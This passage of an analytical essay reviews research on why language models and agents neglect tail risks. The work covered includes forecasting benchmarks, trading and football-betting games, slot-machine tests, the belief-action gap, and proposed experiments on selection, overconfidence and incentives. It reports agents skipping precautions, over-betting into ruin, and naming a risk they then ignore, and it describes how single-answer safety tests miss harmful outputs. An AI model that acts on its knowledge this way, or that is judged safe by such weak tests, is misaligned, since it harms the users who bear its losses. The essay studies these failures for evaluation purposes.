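where F(x) is the forecast chance of an outcome no higher than x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. A single Brier score can never exceed 1, but CRPS has no upper limit, because a forecast that stretches far above the outcome is penalised at every threshold along the way.

Merrill and colleagues tested nine thresholds on the measles data, spread across the range of actual outcomes. Stronger models did better at every one. The poor CRPS must therefore come largely from outside that range, where models gave non-negligible probability to case numbers higher than almost any that occurred. A test that only measures how well models predict whether cases will pass some plausible number would miss this.

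### Too much growth, or too little crash?

The losses were concentrated at the 90th percentile. Stronger models set their 90th percentile higher, while their 10th percentile stayed about the same relative to outcomes. They also gave wider ranges overall, with a correlation of +0.73 between capability and width in the strategy games. Overconfident finance executives, by contrast, gave ranges that were too narrow. Merrill and colleagues describe the models' error as overcommitment, meaning that stronger models detect growth better and then extend it too far.

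The coverage figures complicate this account. On measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have, so that percentile was usually much too low. Stronger models set it higher, which brought their coverage closer to 90%, but they can still score worse if a few of their forecasts are far too high.

Suppose eight outbreaks reach 100 cases and two end at 20. A cautious forecaster gives a 90th percentile of 80 for all ten. A bolder one gives 120 for seven of the larger outbreaks, 80 for the eighth and 10,000 for each of the two smaller ones. Nine of the ten outcomes fall below the bolder forecaster's figures, which is perfect coverage for a 90th percentile, while only two fall below the cautious forecaster's. But the bolder forecaster's average loss is 203, compared with 16 for the cautious one.

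Something like this probably happened with measles. The best models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while three others had averages above 100,000. Inverse scaling on CRPS may therefore reflect a minority of wildly wrong forecasts more than a general decline in judgement. Those forecasts could still do the most harm to someone who acts on a single forecast.

A forecast that is far too high can exaggerate a risk or hide one, depending on what is growing. In an epidemic, it exaggerates the danger and might lead to an unnecessary lockdown. For an investor, growth is good, so the same error makes a boom look better than it is. Say a house costs $300,000, and a model's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for its future price are $250,000, $320,000 and $400,000. A common rule of thumb weights these at 30%, 40% and 30%, which gives an expected gain of $23,000. If the 90th percentile were $600,000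 instead, the expected gain would be $83,000. The 10th percentile would still be $250,000, but the buyer would have a much stronger reason to borrow.

The lower figures were not always sound either. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile at the two longest ranges, five times as many as should have, so the models seriously underestimated falls in the treasury. But across the four quantities that often fall, this kind of error was unrelated to capability (+0.01). This looks like a blind spot that stronger and weaker models share.

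Like any 80% range, these forecasts also say little about truly rare events, because their lowest figure is the 10th percentile.

### A newer test with the opposite result

In November 2026, an overlapping team published a larger version of the benchmark in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). They tested 24 models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, both more capable than any in the May study. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same point so they could compare forecasts with the spread of outcomes rather than a single result.

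This time, more capable models gave better forecasts of the whole distribution in every simulation. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.59 in Freeciv, +0.75 for epidemics and +0.82 in a version of the city-building game SimCity. In Freeciv it was positive at every range tested.

The November paper does not cite the May one or explain why the results differ. Newer models may have overcome the problem, but at least nine of the 24 had also been in the May panel. The shorter range doesn't explain the difference either, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns ahead, the longest range in the new Freeciv test.

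The choice of questions is a more likely reason. The new Freeciv test had no questions about the treasury's size, which showed the strongest inverse scaling in May. It also generally left out civilizations that died out in any of the 1,000 replays, which would have removed some of the most dramatic collapses. The new epidemic test identified the subject as a disease, included enough information to work out its course from standard equations, and covered forecasts 20 or 40 days ahead instead of up to 210.

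Together, the two papers suggest that inverse scaling occurs only on certain tasks, especially long-range forecasts of explosive growth with little context. They do not support a general rule that stronger models are worse at foreseeing reversals.

Better relative performance did not make the models good forecasters. In Freeciv, none of them beat a simple method that added the average change seen in other games to the current value. Lee and colleagues also found that the models' upper estimates were usually too low. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. For the measles outbreaks, the share was 82% at 20 weeks, and telling the models what the data was did not fix the problem.

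The November test also included direct questions about rare events, those that happened in at most 5% of replays. In the city game these included disasters, and every model overestimated their chances. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less and scored better, with a correlation of +0.75 between capability and accuracy.

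This is limited evidence against the idea that capable models give rare events too little probability. When an event has a 1% chance, a forecast can be too high by 99 points but too low by only one, so mistakes of any kind tend to raise the average forecast. The prompt also named each event, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent at work would think of the possible disaster itself.

In Freeciv, the link between capability and accuracy on rare events was weaker (+0.34) and could be due to chance. The models that did best on rare events were mostly those that gave low probabilities to everything. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of the 24 models on rare events but 22nd on events of moderate probability.

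### Estimates of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and a language model judge extreme outcomes. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the damage from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by attackers with different levels of AI help, up to a system that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. For each part of the calculation, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates in the roles of five invented experts.

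To compare the tails, the researchers subtracted the median from each distribution of total damage and divided by the width of its middle half. The human experts' distribution grew steadily heavier-tailed as the attackers' AI became more capable. The model's distribution showed no clear trend, and its uncertainty was lowest for attackers using the best AI of the time, rather than for those without AI. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

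The experts' growing uncertainty seems reasonable, since nobody had yet seen AI systems as capable as the strongest ones in the exercise. But nobody knows the true damage, so the study cannot show that the experts' tails were the right size. Part of the tail in their combined distribution comes from disagreement. If eight experts expect $1 million in damage and one expects $50 million, the combined distribution has a long tail even if each expert is certain. Five roles played by one model will naturally disagree less, and their estimates did vary less than the experts'.

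The study also provides little evidence on whether the problem grows with capability, because the estimates all came from one model and only the attackers' capability varied. Murray and colleagues would have needed to repeat the exercise with weaker and stronger models to find out whether better ones leave out more of the tail.

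## Is the risk unseen, or seen and disregarded?

The overconfidence view predicts that traders misjudge risk, while the incentive view predicts that they judge it accurately but act no differently as a result. The remedies differ, even though a trader's positions look the same in either case.

Suppose the true chance of a crash is 5% a year, and a bank holds back a trader's bonus for five years and cancels it if a crash comes. If she knows the odds, she sees a 23% chance of losing the bonus, which gives her a reason to be careful. If she puts the chance of a crash at 0.5% a year, she sees only a 2.5% chance of losing it, so the contract barely affects her. She needs better data or training in calibration before the contract can make her much more careful.

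### Bankers who bought houses

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested the common suspicion that Wall Street saw the American housing crash coming and kept selling mortgage securities for the bonuses. They looked at what people in the business did with their own money. They took 400 midlevel managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into securities for investors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006. They used public records to trace each manager's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

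They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who worked at similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who foresaw the crash might have kept selling mortgage securities at work, but he had no reason to gamble his own savings on house prices.

The managers did not sell early. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also kept buying second homes and more expensive replacement homes. The table shows how many of each the three groups bought per 100 homeowners.

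| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securitisation managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Stock analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, only the managers' lead over the analysts in 2005 was too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more reckless. In Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, the managers' lead over the analysts in 2004–2005 was about four times as large as in New York, but that comparison includes only 52 people.

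Compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000, the managers' home purchases and sales also lowered their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those at firms that invested in them, although critics most often accuse the issuers of having known about the risk.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether the managers had shifted the risk to someone else. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the purchase price throughout the decade, as the other groups did, and they did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They might still have bet against housing through the stock market, which property records would not show. The study also provides little evidence of how they viewed subprime loans, since they were not subprime borrowers.

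The results are good evidence that these managers did not confidently expect a crash, but weaker evidence about whether they saw a tail risk. Suppose a manager thought there was a 10% chance that prices would fall 30% and a 90% chance that they would rise 8%. He would expect an average gain of 4.2%, so he could sensibly buy a second home while fully aware that prices might crash.

The study also cannot explain why the managers failed to see the crash coming. People who earn their living from mortgages may persuade themselves that house prices are unlikely to fall, in which case their pay caused the mistaken belief. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing pay alone may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

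A manager could also have described the bubble accurately in a meeting and never thought of it while looking at houses. House purchases cannot rule this out, because they reveal a manager's beliefs only if he acted on them. This possibility is easier to study in language models, because researchers can ask a model about a risk and then give it a decision that depends on that risk.

### Models that can name the crisis

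The more capable language models tended to forecast hyperinflation worse, even when they knew which country's prices they were forecasting. To test whether they lacked the relevant knowledge, Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the country's economy in each of the 12 episodes. The models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four, got all 12 right.

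Even the two misses were reasonable, since both concerned Indonesia in 1993–1997 and the models accurately described the boom before the currency collapsed in late 1997. But the test is limited because its questions covered the period before the forecast, not what happened next. A model can correctly report that Brazil had hyperinflation in the late 1980s without accounting for how such episodes end.

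The Brazilian forecast described earlier is more direct evidence, because Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned currency reform and then followed the trend anyway. The forecast was wrong by a factor of millions, and extending a trend for too long is enough to produce an error that large. Prices that rise by 40% a month multiply by about ten million in four years.

Merrill and colleagues also tried a vaguer reminder, a sentence saying that the current trend might or might not continue, but the stronger models still did worse on both hyperinflation and COVID-19. The researchers could not explain why naming the subject helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. One transcript also cannot establish how often a model considers a reversal and then ignores it.

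### A trading game with tomorrow's newspaper

Games in which a model has to stake money are a better test of whether it uses its knowledge than forecasts are, because it loses nothing when a forecast is wrong. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), Bell, Haghani and White of the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four models the text of a *Wall Street Journal* front page a day before publication, with any mention of market moves removed. The models could bet on or against US shares and government bonds, with borrowed money if they wished. Each game had 15 trading days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, and each model played ten times.

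The models started with an imaginary $1 million and had to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor for whom this was all their financial wealth. Bell and colleagues judged their stakes by a rule named after the economist Robert Merton. Suppose an investor stakes a share f of her wealth on a bet with an average return of μ and a standard deviation of σ. If γ measures her aversion to risk, she wants to maximise

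fμ − γf²σ²/2.

The best share is f = μ/(γσ²), which gives her wealth a standard deviation of fσ = (μ/σ)/γ, her Sharpe ratio divided by her risk aversion.

Bell and colleagues put a typical investor's risk aversion at between 2 and 4. The right daily volatility is the Sharpe ratio divided by risk aversion. For a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about the best any standard model achieved, that is between 7.5% and 15%. The standard models' daily volatility was between 19% and 39%. The last column of the table applies the rule to each model's own Sharpe ratio.

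| | Average final wealth | Sharpe ratio per day | Average stock bet, as a multiple of wealth | Daily volatility | Volatility under the Merton rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Standard versions** | | | | | |
| Claude | $2.59 million | 0.31 | 10.8 | 33% | 8–16% |
| ChatGPT | $1.47 million | 0.21 | 6.9 | 19% | 5–11% |
| Grok | $0.97 million | 0.12 | 11.9 | 35% | 3–6% |
| Gemini | $0.49 million | 0.02 | 11.7 | 39% | 0.5–1% |
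| **Stronger versions** | | | | | |
| Claude | $3.34 million | 0.50 | 5.2 | 20% | 13–25% |
| ChatGPT | $2.76 million | 0.34 | 6.1 | 27% | 9–17% |
| Gemini | $0.53 million | 0.16 | 14.6 | 53% | 4–8% |
| **After reading the authors' book** | | | | | |
| Claude | $1.37 million | 0.47 | 1.7 | 5% | 12–24% |
| ChatGPT | $1.20 million | 0.32 | 1.1 | 4% | 8–16% |
| Gemini | $1.30 million | 0.22 | 3.3 | 10% | 6–11% |
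| Grok | $1.12 million | 0.14 | 2.2 | 6% | 4–7% |

All four models could explain how to bet on a biased coin. They used the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth and is equivalent to the Merton rule with a risk aversion of 1. Bell and colleagues conclude that the models knew the theory but could not apply it once the problem involved stocks and bonds instead of coins.

This fits Grok and Gemini better than Claude and ChatGPT. Under the Kelly rule, volatility should equal the Sharpe ratio, which would be 31% for the standard Claude and 21% for the standard ChatGPT. Their actual volatility was 33% and 19%. They may therefore have bet roughly as the Kelly rule recommends and neglected only the instruction to play as an ordinary investor, who is more averse to risk than the rule assumes. The match could also be a coincidence, because no model knew its Sharpe ratio in advance.

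Overconfidence is another possible explanation. If gains and losses were the same size, Claude's 33% volatility would suit a typical investor who expected to be right between 78% and 90% of the time, but Claude was right 61% of the time. Bell and colleagues think no reasonable expectation could justify such large bets, but they do not report asking the models how often they expected to be right.

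Greater capability did not reliably make the bets safer. The stronger Claude halved its bets and stayed within the rule's recommended range. ChatGPT and Gemini took more risk than before, though ChatGPT's better forecasts justified some of the increase. Gemini's daily return averaged 8.3%, but it lost almost half its money. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which for Gemini was 0.083 − 0.533²/2 = −0.059, or a loss of about 6% a day.

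Reading the book, which is about how much to invest rather than what to invest in, cut volatility by at least three-quarters for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their ability to predict the market hardly changed. Both results are what one would expect if the models already had the relevant knowledge and needed a prompt to use it. But Claude and ChatGPT ended up well below the recommended range, so the book may just have made them more cautious. The authors also have an interest in showing that their own book works, and they did not test whether another book, or a single sentence about caution, would work as well.

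The runs were also small. Each model made similar bets in all ten games, so its Sharpe ratio is based on little more than 15 days of results and has a standard error of about 0.26. The ranking of the models could easily be due to luck. The size of their bets is more reliable, because the models chose it. Stronger models have since replaced all of them.

People had similar trouble. When Elm Wealth gave 120 finance-trained adults $50 each to play the game, they broke even on average and about one in six went bust. A handful of very successful professional traders did much better, and most chose sensible stakes. That gives the skill view some support, but the firm picked these traders by invitation.

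### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) was a longer test that gave models a whole season to learn from their mistakes. Five models each received a bankroll, normalised here to £100,000, to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They had decades of match data and could write their own forecasting programs. Each model went through the season five times.

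The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly rule. For a bet that pays r pounds of profit per pound staked and wins with probability p, the rule says to stake a share

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

of the bankroll. If a bet pays 2 to 1 and has a 40% chance of winning, the right stake is (0.8 − 0.6)/2, or 10%. If f is zero or negative, the bettor should stake nothing. The models had to place at least one bet on each match day, but they could bet a penny, so a cautious model could have kept almost all its money.

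| | Average return | Worst run | Forecast error compared with the bookmakers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% | +0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided losing everything in at least one run. Both usually bet by a systematic rule, and in one run GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after working out that it could not beat the bookmakers.

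Grady and colleagues blame weak prediction more than poor staking. The last column compares log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Higher log loss is worse, and every model's was higher than the bookmakers'. If a bettor follows the Kelly rule at fair odds, each bet changes the logarithm of her wealth, on average, by the bookmaker's log loss minus her own. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets. Over that many bets, with a gap of −0.016 on each, she would lose about 84% of her money. GPT-5.4 lost far less because it staked far less than the Kelly rule would have had her stake.

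A model that forecasts worse than the bookmakers should bet almost nothing, so it can lose heavily only if it also overrates its forecasts. In these runs, much of the risk seems to have gone unseen.

Some failures are harder to explain that way. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of what the Kelly rule recommends, a common precaution against forecasting errors. The function could never stake more than 25% of the bankroll, even on a certainty. But repeated formatting errors kept Kimi from running it, and it ended the season by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on one match.

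In three written reviews of its performance during one run, GLM-5 correctly attributed its losses to a fixed estimate of how often matches are drawn and an exaggerated home advantage, but it did not act on these findings. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that an apparent opportunity involving Burnley, a newly promoted team, was implausible, but still bet as its forecasting program recommended. That case is less clear-cut, because the researchers had told the models to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to wipe out their bankroll if they did not.

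Claude Opus 4.6 did no better when given more than 30 research papers, but the experts' checklist for judging strategies seemed to help. With the checklist, it lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. However, results varied widely from run to run, and the benchmark covers only one season. A human specialist made 5.1% with only 39 bets, and his own model put his chance of losing money at 38%.

### Slot machines and chasing losses

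*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine, where, unlike in football betting, they could not find an advantage. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best strategy was to stop at once. The models started with $100 and played until they stopped or went bankrupt. The paper uses "addiction" to describe a pattern of behaviour and does not claim that models feel cravings.

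When every bet was fixed at $10, each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of its games. When the models could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. The researchers also tested three of the models with the fixed bet set to the largest amount allowed when models could choose. Freedom to choose still led to more bankruptcies on average, so larger bets were not the only reason for the increase.

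The problem seems to arise when models choose again after a loss. After one loss, models that could choose their stake raised it, as a share of their balance, by an average of 58%. For example, a model that bet $20 out of $100 and lost would next bet about $25 of its remaining $80. The researchers then gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
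| --- | --- |
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Model chooses any stake up to its balance every round | 80% |

Some of this jump may have other causes. Losing a $70 bet leaves $30, too little for another bet of the same size. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama placed no bet in 44 of 100 games with a fixed stake, so the rule affected whether it gambled as well as how it responded to losses.

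In a related investment game, asking models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and models often raised their targets as they played. Telling them to maximise their final balance made no clear difference in that game. In the slot-machine game, however, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting.

That last result suggests that some models could work out that the game was a losing one, but did so only when prompted. Ignorance may also explain part of the behaviour, because half of the slot-machine prompts left out information about probabilities. The six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

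Lee and colleagues also used the internal activity of two of the models just before each bet to predict how aggressively they would bet. The predictions were only partly successful, explaining at most 17% of the variation on the slot machine. Strengthening the pattern of activity used for prediction did not change the stakes, but strengthening a different pattern, built by contrasting the model's bold and cautious bets, raised them.

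A signal that lets researchers detect risky betting may not control the betting. But the signal tracked the size of the bets rather than the danger of ruin, so it is not evidence that the model recognised the danger and bet anyway.

### Knowledge left unused

An agent may take a risk because it does not know about it, because it does not care, or because it has the relevant knowledge but does not use it when deciding. Kimi's last bet is an extreme example of the third. The model had written a function that would have prevented the bet, so it did not lack the knowledge. It also gained nothing by risking its bankroll, so a faulty incentive does not explain the bet.

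In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same three-way distinction and try to measure it. They define the gap as the value an agent loses by not choosing the best action, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. In the earlier example, an agent skips a one-minute backup that would save two hours of repairs on average. The gap is almost two hours if the agent cares about that time. If it doesn't care, the gap is zero, and the fault lies in its preferences.

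The researchers tested a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to collect a key and reach a goal on a grid. Letting the model reason before moving reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27 on the study's scale. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway. The average figures are less certain because the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its moves. When the model reasoned first, their estimate predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore be error in that estimate.

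Other studies have found similar gaps. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents scored almost perfectly on general questions about risky actions. They did worse at recognising the same risks in a specific situation, and worse still at avoiding them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Its written reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model did not reliably choose that option.

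Estimates of the gap's size depend heavily on what counts as knowledge. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, as it read medical cases. Given one hazardous case and one harmless one, the classifier ranked the hazardous case higher 98% of the time, but the model detected only 45% of hazards in its written answers. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things, and a model may not be able to use the information that researchers can extract from it.

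A stricter test counts only the knowledge a model writes down. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which covers cancer treatment, models mentioned the correct next step but failed to choose it in 3% to 9% of cases. This happened most often in the most cautious models, which tended to list the right treatment and then ask for more information. Failing to use knowledge can therefore make a model too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

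Where an agent already has the right knowledge, building it into the procedure may be enough. A program that passed every bet through Kimi's own staking function would have limited Kimi's last bet to a quarter of its bankroll. But the function can't correct wrong probabilities. If a model estimates a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet when the true chance is 45%, even a quarter of the Kelly stake risks 5% of the bankroll on a bet that loses money on average.

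## Tests that could tell the causes apart

An agent may skip a backup because selection favoured the habit, because it underrates the danger, because it has no reason to care about the loss, or because it fails to use what it knows. Ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish these causes, and most would not detect the problem at all. A benchmark score is an average, so a model that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks scores only about 0.01 percentage points lower than one that never does. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that model has a 95% chance of causing no disaster.

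### How many clean runs are enough?

If a model fails at a rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, the rate of bad reactions is probably below 1 in 500.

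A developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, a million uses would produce about 100 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects failures the same way, multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, and notes that the result depends on what counts as a failure.

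A count of zero harms is also only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for side effects. If a test of an AI agent stopped when the task ended, it would miss a corrupted file that nobody opened until a month later.

The runs must also be independent. If a developer makes 300 attempts at each of 100 tasks, but each task either always or never causes a failure, the 30,000 attempts count as only 100 independent trials. A result with no failures then excludes only failure rates above about 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how AI developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of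 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A rate reported as 0% without the number of trials may be rounded.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 clean runs, the odds of the higher rate fall only from 1 to 0.77. If the two candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the odds fall to 0.07. A benchmark of that size is therefore useful for common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

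Evidence builds up much faster when two hypotheses predict very different results. If a procedure makes a dangerous model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean runs of the benchmark for telling a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. To separate the causes of a blind spot, researchers can count how often an agent skips a precaution in situations where the causes predict different rates, instead of waiting for disasters.

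### A test for selection

The test for selection is only a proposal. Researchers would train 200 copies of one small agent on tasks in which it can skip a safety check. The payoffs could match the managers' example: 1 point for checking, 1.2 for skipping without an accident, and −100 for an accident, which follows 1% of skips. The researchers would remove accidents from the sampled episodes for half the copies and leave them in for the other half. They would then select the highest-scoring tenth of each group and test both the selected and the rejected copies on new tasks with accidents included.

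Everything else would stay the same, including the starting model, the tasks and the number of attempts. Every copy's instructions would include the true accident rate, so the groups would have the same information. The training method should not divide rewards by their standard deviation, because that can favour skipping even when the sample contains accidents.

A copy that skips a share s of its checks averages 1 + 0.2s points in the group without accidents and 1 − 0.812s in the group where accidents happen at their proper rate. If it skips half of them, it averages 1.10 in the first group and 0.59 in the second. Selection should therefore favour skipping in the first group and checking in the second. The second group needs many accidents, though, or the top scorers would be copies that skipped checks and got lucky.

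The researchers would measure how often each copy skips the check rather than how often it has an accident, because a difference in skipped checks can be detected with far fewer tasks. They would need about 400 independent tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between skipping 40% and 50% of checks. The resulting accident rates would be 0.4% and 0.5%, and the same chance of detecting that difference would require about 70,000 tasks per group.

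If the chosen copies skipped no more often than the rejected ones when accidents were missing, that would be evidence against selection as the cause. If the chosen copies skipped more often whether or not accidents were missing, the missing accidents could not be the main reason, and the researchers should check whether the reward fully penalizes accidents.

### A test for overconfidence

A comparison of Llama 3.1 models before and after later training is a close precedent for this test. Merrill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the chat version of Llama 2 forecast worse than its base version. Neither comparison can show which part of the later training caused the decline.

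A sharper test, again only proposed, would train two sets of copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. One set would receive the ordinary reward for right answers, and the other would receive that reward minus a Brier penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Before and after training, researchers would ask the models to forecast events in a simulated world, which could be replayed many times to measure the true probabilities. The events would have chances of 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, because training could improve forecasts of common events and worsen forecasts of rare ones. An event with a 0.1% chance would occur on average once in a thousand replays, so estimating its probability to within about 10% of the true value would take about 100,000 replays.

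The researchers would record how often outcomes fell below and above each forecast range, and score the whole distribution with a measure such as CRPS. They would need a different score for the rarest events, because the Brier score barely penalises errors there. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that depends roughly on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. Users can also set it to penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

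If copies trained on the ordinary reward were no more overconfident than the original model at any level of rarity, that would be evidence against this cause. If both sets became equally overconfident, something other than the missing penalty would be responsible.

Finance researchers usually attribute overconfidence to past success rather than training, and that idea is easier to test. A model could bet on ten tosses of a coin that it has been told is fair, then give forecast ranges on an unrelated subject. About 17% of runs would win at least seven tosses, and another 17% would lose at least seven. The tosses contain no information about skill, so winning would not justify narrower ranges. Regression to the mean might explain the results in the studies of analysts and executives, but it could not explain them here because luck alone would decide which runs won.

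### A test for incentives

This test changes who bears the loss and keeps the facts the same. In the earlier database example, a one-minute backup guards against a 2% chance of 100 hours of repairs. In one version of the task, the repair time is subtracted from the agent's score. In the other, the user does the repairs and the score counts only completed changes. The researchers would ask the agent for the probability of corruption in a separate conversation, because stating it during the task might prompt the agent to be careful.

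If the incentive view is right, the agent will state a probability of about 2% in both versions but make fewer backups when the user bears the loss. An equal number of backups would be evidence against this view. If the stated probability also fell when the user bore the loss, the reward might have distorted the agent's beliefs, as pay may have distorted those of the mortgage managers.

Nobody appears to have run this test on rare losses, but the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues covers part of it. They asked models for both a probability and a decision, though the model always paid for its own failures. Charging a client the dollar for each failure in half the trials would make it a test of incentives.

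An agent may not care about a score it only reads about in a prompt, or it may take the wording as a hint about what the researchers want. Researchers could instead use training documents to change what the agent believes about the grader, as in the o3 experiment. Another option, which would take more resources, is to train two copies on the same accidents and subtract the damage from the reward of only one. Only that copy would have a reason to prevent accidents, though both would have seen how often they happen.

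### Matching results to causes

In one more measurement, the researchers would remind the agent of its own estimate and the cost of repairs just before it acts. This would help to identify knowledge that the agent has but doesn't use. The table shows the results expected if each cause acts alone.

| Cause | Stated chance of a loss | Chosen versions, compared with rejected ones | When the loss moves from user to agent | After a reminder of its own estimate |
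| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | No firm prediction | Fewer precautions, mainly if accidents were missing | Little change | Little change |
| Overconfidence | Too low, and lower after training | No firm prediction | Little change | Little change |
| Incentives | About right | Fewer precautions even if accidents were present, when the reward omits them | More precautions | Little change |
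| Knowledge left unused | About right | No firm prediction | Little change | More precautions |

Imagine that researchers tested an agent on the database task, with 500 independent tasks in each condition, and got these invented results.

| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Stated chance of corruption (the truth is 2%) | 0.4%, both before and after training |
| Backups by chosen and rejected versions, accidents missing | 41% and 40% |
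| Backups when the user bears the loss | 40% |
| Backups when the agent bears the loss | 43% |
| Backups after a reminder of its own estimate | 85% |

The agent underrates the risk by a factor of five, but this apparent overconfidence cannot explain the missing backups. Even at its estimate of 0.4%, a one-minute backup saves an average of 24 minutes of repairs, so an agent that acted on that estimate would always make one. Training did not cause the underestimate, because the estimate was just as low before training.

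The chosen versions made slightly more backups than the rejected ones, so there is no sign of selection. The three-point rise when the agent bears the loss has a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be due to chance. Only the reminder made a big difference, which suggests that the agent had the relevant knowledge but wasn't using it.

A reminder might also prompt the agent to make backups whatever number it contains. To check, the researchers could tell the agent that the chance was one in a million, which is too low to justify spending a minute on a backup. If the backup rate still rose to 85%, the agent would be reacting to the mention of danger rather than using the figure.

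Real agents may have several of these problems at once, and one can hide another. An agent that puts the chance of corruption at one in a million expects to lose almost nothing by skipping the backup in either version of the incentive test, so it would skip it in both, even if it cared only about its own score. The researchers would have to tell it the true odds and repeat the test before they could rule out bad incentives.

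### Sampling more than one answer

Counting precautions works only when researchers know which precautions to look for. To find unexpected failures, they need methods that elicit rare behaviour directly.

A simple way to improve safety tests is to ask the same question more than once. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Many safety tests instead have the model choose the most likely word every time and check that one answer. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 16 random answers have about a 15% chance of including one, but the answer made from the most likely words will often be safe.

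In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They counted a prompt as a failure if at least one of eight random answers was harmful, then calculated the share of these failures that a single-answer test would miss. These are four of their seven models.

| Model | Failures with one answer | Failures with eight answers | Share of failures hidden |
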